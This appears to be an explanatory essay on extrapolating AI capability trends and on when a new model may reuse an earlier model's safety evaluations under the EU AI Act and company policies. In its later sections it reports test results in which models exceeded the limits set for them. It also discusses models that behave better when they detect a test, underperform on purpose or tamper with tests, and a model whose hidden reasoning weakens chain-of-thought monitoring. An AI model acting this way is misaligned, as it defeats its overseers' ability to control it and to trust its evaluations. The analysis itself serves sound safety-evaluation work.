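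If the finding is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) does the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of the progress comes from training compute, which hasn't accelerated, so algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate of progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, speeding up algorithmic progress by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the speed-up today is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own at about 12.

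A fixed speed-up, even a large one, wouldn't keep progress fast forever. In the economic model, the growth of research effort sets the long-run rate, so AI's help would have to keep increasing. Compute growth of 3.3-fold a year matches Whitfill and colleagues' seven-month doubling time. Based on their appendix, if that growth fell by half, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.4 every year, on top of hiring, to make up for it.

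Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because progress roughly doubled when labour sped up but compute did not. He adds that compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some algorithms may be discoverable only with larger training runs. He therefore finds it much more likely than before that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

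Alternatively, Anthropic's models may have sped up simply because they got large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI's did. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast on Epoch's index in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor.

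The two explanations fit similar scores but lead to different forecasts. A speed-up from reinforcement learning should fade as that stage of training uses up its share of the compute budget, whereas a speed-up from AI researchers could compound. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist didn't, and it also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. Until more of that evidence is public, a forecaster should give both explanations some weight and keep separate dates for them, as in the first two rows of the table above.

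She should not halve the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's assessment. That figure comes from public models released in 2026, so it already includes any speed-up that has reached them. The April 2027 date requires a further doubling of the pace.

### Why horizons grow at all

Compute and research labour are inputs, and knowing their amounts does not explain why more of them should let a system finish longer tasks. Two researchers have tried to explain this by breaking tasks into steps.

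Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, treats a long task as a draw of many subtasks from a large pool. If the system fails at each subtask with probability $P$, it completes a task of $n$ subtasks with probability $(1-P)^n$. The 50% horizon is then

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.69}{P}.$$

A system that fails 2% of subtasks has a horizon of about 34 subtasks, and one that fails 1% has a horizon of about 69. So a horizon that doubles every few months is the same as a failure rate that halves every few months.

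Sourbut's best guess is that the failure rate falls because models have practised more subtasks like the ones they meet. Developers have increased training data roughly exponentially, so the horizon would follow a power law in data. Sourbut compares this to Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a similar percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Under this law, cost falls at a steady rate over time only while production grows exponentially, and falls more slowly if that growth slows.

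If this is right, a forecaster can extrapolate horizons against data instead of dates, but only in fields where developers can collect or generate enough practice. Coding and mathematics qualify, but Sourbut expects little of that skill to carry over to medical discovery or robotics. In May 2026 he also expected horizon growth to slow "quite soon", because the compute for this kind of practice was growing perhaps tenfold a year and would have to fall back to about fourfold. Kinniment and colleagues found no slowdown six months later. The theory still lacks a good measure of relevant data and doesn't explain why models do better when they think for longer.

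*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, starts from oddities in METR's data. For example, horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at the same rate, although reliable success ought to be harder. METR's formula also makes similar errors for groups of similar models, and for groups of tasks.

Ududec assumes that every step of a task is necessary. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of doing step $i$ well enough after succeeding at the steps before it, the chance of finishing is

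$$\pi_1 \pi_2 \cdots \pi_n = \exp\Big(-\sum_i -\ln \pi_i\Big).$$

Each term $-\ln \pi_i$ is small for a step the system nearly always gets right and large for one it usually gets wrong. Ududec lets the sum grow as some power of the task's length, with adjustments for each model and task. When he fits this version to METR's data, the errors no longer show a pattern across models, but they still show one across tasks, and he doesn't know why.

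If tasks are chains of steps, that could also explain why the horizons at the two success rates grew together. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, however good the system is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured figure was about 25%. If failures add up as some other power of task length, and that power is the same for every system, the percentage is different but still stays fixed as systems improve.

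This justifies forecasting the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon only for systems that fail in the same way. A model that keeps learning during a task might fail less often at step 500 than at step 5. Neither theory can predict how fast a new design's failure rate will fall, so neither can replace the measured rate.

### Which drivers reach the new design

Suppose that the imaginary 2027 model replaces attention with a fixed-size memory. The drivers of the transformers' trend would reach it to different degrees.

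| Driver | Does it act on the new model? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing compute | Yes, if the design runs well on the same chips | Money, chips and electricity |
| More reinforcement learning | Probably, if the same tasks and rewards work | Its share of the compute budget |
| Better algorithms for transformers | Only those that don't depend on attention | Fewer researchers working on transformers |
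| AI help with research | Yes, but perhaps less at first, since AI knows more about transformers | Compute for experiments |

In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a new design can raise the level once through a better $A$, or change the growth rate for as long as the design lasts through a different $\gamma$. If small training runs gave an estimated $\gamma$ of 0.6 for the new model instead of 0.45, and everything else stayed the same, its horizon would double every 2.7 months instead of every 3.6.

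Small runs are the only evidence about the new design's rate before release, but they are inconclusive because small models can only do short tasks and the exponent may be different for long ones. Without small runs, the forecaster should keep the old rate as her central guess and widen the range. She should widen it less on the slow side than on the fast side, because developers can still go back to the transformer.

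### Conditions for leaving the class

An exit condition is an observation, chosen in advance, that would make the forecaster stop using the class. Anthropic has published something similar for its own safety decisions. Cotra explains that under its July 2026 policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold. Capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs.

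This has the right parts: a measure, a baseline and a cause. But it has been difficult to apply. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Much of the evidence is secret, and "plausibly" leaves room for argument, so a forecaster outside the company does better with conditions she can check herself.

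For the 2027 model, and a forecast of a month-long horizon by September 2027, they might be:

- The new model fails in a different pattern. Its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, or more than half of it.
- METR can't measure it, because it passes nearly every task or needs a scaffold that no other system can use.
- Two successive leading models fall below a quarter of the trend line.
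- The company discloses that the model learned from something other than human text and scored tasks.

The last condition can apply on release day, but the third takes much longer. If the doubling time went from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the horizon would be half the trend value after 7.2 months and a quarter of it after 14.4 months. A factor-of-two gap is within the error of a single measurement, so a forecaster who watches only the scores may learn about a slowdown a year late. Forecasters should also follow drivers such as chip orders, where the change shows up earlier.

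The old record can still be useful after a condition fails. If compute growth halves as expected, she adjusts the rate and keeps the class. If the horizon falls below a quarter of the value on the line she has already adjusted, something she didn't list is affecting it, and she can no longer base the forecast on the class.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to extend a trend further than the thing driving it can grow. A forecaster can catch this by calculating the inputs her forecast needs. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 10% of a company's compute, and that amount grows tenfold a year while the company's total compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning would use 25% of the total after one year and 63% after two, and after three it would need 156%. The same growth therefore cannot continue for three years, however well the trend fits past data.

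Redefining the class after a miss is harder to catch, because there is usually a good reason for the new definition. A forecaster whose forecast, based on the trend since 2019, was too low might decide that only reasoning models belong in the class. The warning sign is that nobody mentioned this boundary until the result came in, and the old forecast has disappeared from the record. She can change the class, but she should first score the old forecast and then test the new class only on later models.

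Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revise their forecast openly in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months and listed the reasons, which included METR's new task set and three newly tested models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AI would need to replace all of a company's software engineers, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months, and no measurement of the trend could confirm or refute it. A revision should list a change in the required horizon separately, so that readers can see how much it moved the date.

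A forecaster can also change the scoring rule. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They published all three numbers and explained their choice. A forecaster who waits for the results can choose the most flattering rule, so she should write the rule down with the forecast.

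Adding a new data source at the end of a series can look like a change in the trend. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's speed-up was about 1.7 times in an earlier estimate and 1.9 times after recent internal models were added. Internal models are ahead of public ones, so adding them only at the end of a series bends it upwards, unless the earlier points also come from inside the company or are dated by when the model existed rather than when it was released.

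A forecast can also lack drivers without this being obvious. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tie time horizons to effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and they admit that people disagree strongly about the shape of that relationship. Readers can at least see the disagreement and what a slower compute build-out would do to the forecast. A reader can test for missing drivers by halving next year's compute growth and recalculating the date. If the date doesn't move, and the forecaster can't explain why compute shouldn't matter, the forecast only extrapolates a trend.

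## Reusing safety findings from one model for the next

Whenever a new model comes out, companies and regulators face a smaller version of the forecaster's problem. They must decide which of the last model's test results still hold for the new one. If they put the two models in the same class too readily, the new one reaches the public without tests it needed.

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market, must evaluate the models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever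 is higher.

### Capability in the definition, compute in the test

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the law as regulating these models "according to their capabilities". The definition does follow the functional criterion. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces, a model belongs in the class if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

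The same article presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. It sets no equivalent benchmark score, so in practice who has to notify the Commission depends on a structural measure.

One advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate compute in advance and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and lets developers argue that a model is less capable than its compute suggests, using benchmark results that are either measured or forecast from scaling laws.

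The threshold can miss a small model trained to imitate a larger one's outputs, a process called distillation, because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model. A company could use $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a large model and $8 \times 10^{24}$ to train a small one that imitates it. The small model might keep much of the large one's skill, yet the presumption wouldn't apply to it.

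The Commission can put such a model in the class by its own decision. But the criteria for doing so, as the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk) reproduces them, start with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the types of input and output, and list benchmark results later.

The threshold also catches more and more models that are far behind the leading ones. If the compute of leading models grows four- to sixfold a year, models that start at a fixed threshold will be at 16 to 36 times that threshold after two years. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk, but this one predicts less well each year whether a model is among the leaders. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that 5 to 15 companies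 would have these duties, and warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could soon exceed the threshold.

The Commission may revise the compute threshold. It made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

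California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer later adds. The definition has no capability condition, so it leaves out strong models trained with less compute. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties, including explaining in their own safety frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial, so two companies could treat the same change differently.

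### When a changed model becomes a new one

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever its own developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. This classes models by ancestry, as Scott Alexander's family tree does, with one pretraining run as the common ancestor.

A different rule applies to other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text applies this threshold only to other companies.

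The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into a reasoning model took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. That is about a ninth of the European Commission's threshold, though the training changed what the model could do far more than most modifications do. If an outside company had done the same work, the compute rule would not have made it the provider of a new model. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take even less compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit, because most developers who adapt models avoid a provider's obligations.

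The original developer must still test a later version that counts as the same model, because the duty to assess risk lasts for the model's whole life. Whether the two versions count as the same model determines who has that duty. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, covers which findings carry over.

### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

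The drafters of the Code moved away from terms based on descent. Their third draft used "safe-originator model" and "safely derived model", which the technology industry blog Project DisCo criticised as unclear. The final Code uses "similarly safe or safer models". By August 2025, METR had made the same change in a template it wrote to help companies comply, retitling the section "Safely derived models" as "Similarly safe or safer models".

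In the final version, a company compares its new model with a "safe reference model". The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, accepts a reference model that has been through the complete risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know enough about its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The new model then has to meet three conditions, separately for each risk:

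1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on short benchmarks of general capability and of skills relevant to the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think that the risk is higher.

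The second condition is functional. The third concerns design, but it counts a difference only if it has a foreseeable effect on what the model can do, what it tends to do or how well its safeguards work. Sharing an architecture is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to pass.

Passing mostly reduces outside scrutiny. The company no longer has to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release or give them free access to it afterwards. It still has to do its own evaluations, but it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

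### One model taken through the conditions

Suppose the company behind the imaginary 2027 model wants to sell a small, cheap version of it, with the same fixed-size memory in place of attention. Its reference is its last transformer, which went through the full assessment. These are the (invented) results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Old transformer | New small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 2,000 | 71% | 69% |
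| Dangerous biology | 500 | 62% | 58% |
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 40% | 45% |
| Working without supervision | 60 | 35% | 33% |

The new model passes on biological weapons because it scores lower than the old one, the company can't think of any new way the model could lead to that harm, and the model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the old one did.

On cyberattacks it solved 18 tasks and the old model solved 16. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks each is

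$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

which here is about 11 percentage points. The five-point rise could easily be noise, but the data could also hide a rise of 20 points. The Code allows only a negligible margin of error and requires a wide safety margin where measurements are uncertain, so the company shouldn't count this as a pass. To bring the standard error down to one point, it would need nearly 4,900 tasks. Outside evaluators might be cheaper.

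On loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down, the new model scores slightly lower. But the company monitors the old model by reading its chain of thought, and its engineers have noticed that the new model writes less down and keeps more in its memory. This makes the safeguard less effective, so the new model fails the third condition. It may also fail the first if it can process long texts with less compute and so run for weeks, where the old model ran for hours.

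If the engineers had never looked, the company would not have known of any such difference, and only the catch-all about other good reasons could have stopped the model from passing. The change of architecture should prompt them to look. A new transformer trained with different rewards would be less likely to prompt them, though its behaviour might have changed more.

This third condition runs into what Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, because a company can't be confident that the two models' tendencies match until it has measured the new model's. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the same difficulty in its glossary, which defines a "similar model" as one assumed to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools.

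Timing is also a problem. If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a dangerous flaw in it, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. If the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in that period.

### What set off retesting at the companies

AI companies set their own triggers for new evaluations before any of this became law, and the early ones were mostly structural. OpenAI's draft safety framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months'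 worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

Effective compute includes algorithm quality, so these triggers caught more than a FLOP count would. They would still miss a change to the rewards that uses little compute and raises no capability score but teaches a model to cut corners. The time-based deadlines would eventually catch such a change, perhaps months after release.

All three companies have since rewritten their policies. Anthropic's July 2026 version, for example, includes the trigger that compares the pace of AI progress with an earlier baseline. That is a functional measure of AI's effect on research rather than of any one model's conduct.

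The Code covers such changes better than a compute trigger does. A company must update its report to the Commission if a model's tendencies change materially, or if further training, new tools or more compute at run time change what it can do. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing it.

### Behaviour that changes from one model to the next

Models from the same developer can behave very differently. In November 2026, Anthropic released results from tests of whether its models would exceed the limits set for them in a deliberately weakened test environment. According to the news site Help Net Security, Mythos 5 did so in 39% of test scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

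The first model's figure would have been wrong by a factor of 12 for the second model, while the second model's figure would have worked very well for the third. Outsiders could not have predicted this from the structural criterion, because Anthropic has announced no change of architecture between the three. A capability score would not have helped either, since Mythos 5 was not a weak model. The names are also a poor guide, as Mythos 5.2 behaved like Opus 5.5 and very differently from Mythos 5.

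The class that would have given good predictions is probably something like "models trained after Anthropic dealt with this problem". Only people inside the company could have defined that class in advance, and even they would have needed a test to know whether the change had worked.

This is one behaviour at one company, and it changed for the better, so it doesn't show how often behaviour shifts by this much or how often it gets worse. The low figures also call for some caution, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use. The Code's glossary describes a similar problem, counting it as deception if a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms.

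Capability results do put some limit on the harm. Suppose a model does $n$ jobs, misbehaves in a share $r$ of them, and causes average damage $s$ each time it does. The expected harm is

$$H = n\,r\,s.$$

A model that scores no higher than its reference probably can't do much more damage in a single incident, so the Code's second condition gives a rough ceiling on $s$ but doesn't limit $r$. With equal $n$ and $s$, a model that misbehaves in 39% of jobs causes about 12 times the harm of one that misbehaves in 3.3%. The Code's test therefore works better for the risk of people misusing a model to build weapons, where the model's skill matters most, than for loss of control, where its own tendencies matter most.

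Under the working rule, a functional class helps only with the kinds of bad behaviour that developers test for or customers complain about. A structural class might help predict behaviour if it specified the rewards, data and safeguards in enough detail, but companies keep most of these details secret.

Bad findings should carry over more easily than good ones. If one model tampers with its tests, checking related models for the same fault takes little effort, whereas assuming that they share a good model's restraint could cause harm. The Code partly works this way, since a serious incident involving a similar model is a reason for a company to reopen its own assessment. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. The answers could matter for other models too.

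### What it would cost to retest every model

A retest for large changes in behaviour needs few scenarios. If a company expects misbehaviour in 3% of scenarios and runs 20 of them, it should see one case or none. If the true rate has risen to 39%, it should see about eight, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 20,000. Similar scenarios provide less evidence than this calculation assumes, but a few hundred varied ones would catch a change of that size.

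Small differences and rare faults take many more scenarios to detect. Distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% would take about 60,000 scenarios per model. If a company runs $n$ scenarios and sees no misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. It would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 jobs, which matters because a popular model does millions of jobs.

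Full evaluations also need people and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. At the current rate, the time horizon of the leading models grows by about 19% in those four weeks, so a company that waits releases a model that is somewhat behind. Waiting also delays safety fixes. When a company has trained a better-behaved version, the worse one stays in use for four more weeks during testing.

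The number of versions also grows quickly, since five fine-tuned variants with four sets of tools and three sets of safeguards make 60 combinations. Under the Code, companies concentrate on the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. This is sensible, but the safety of the other versions has to be inferred.

Regulators can do little of the evaluation themselves. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff. Suppose evaluating a model for one risk takes five people 20 days. If all 36 staff did nothing else for 220 working days a year, the unit could finish 79 evaluations, enough to test about 20 models for the Code's four main risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation of people). The drafting chairs wanted a unit of 100.

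These costs are a good reason not to repeat every expert study for every version, but a weak reason to skip automated behaviour tests, which need mostly compute and can run overnight. A company could reasonably rely on a long study of a more capable model's biological weapons skills when assessing a small one, while testing each new version's behaviour from scratch, even when versions share a pretraining run. It should keep some test scenarios private and replace them regularly. If the automated tests show a change, it should then run the expert studies.
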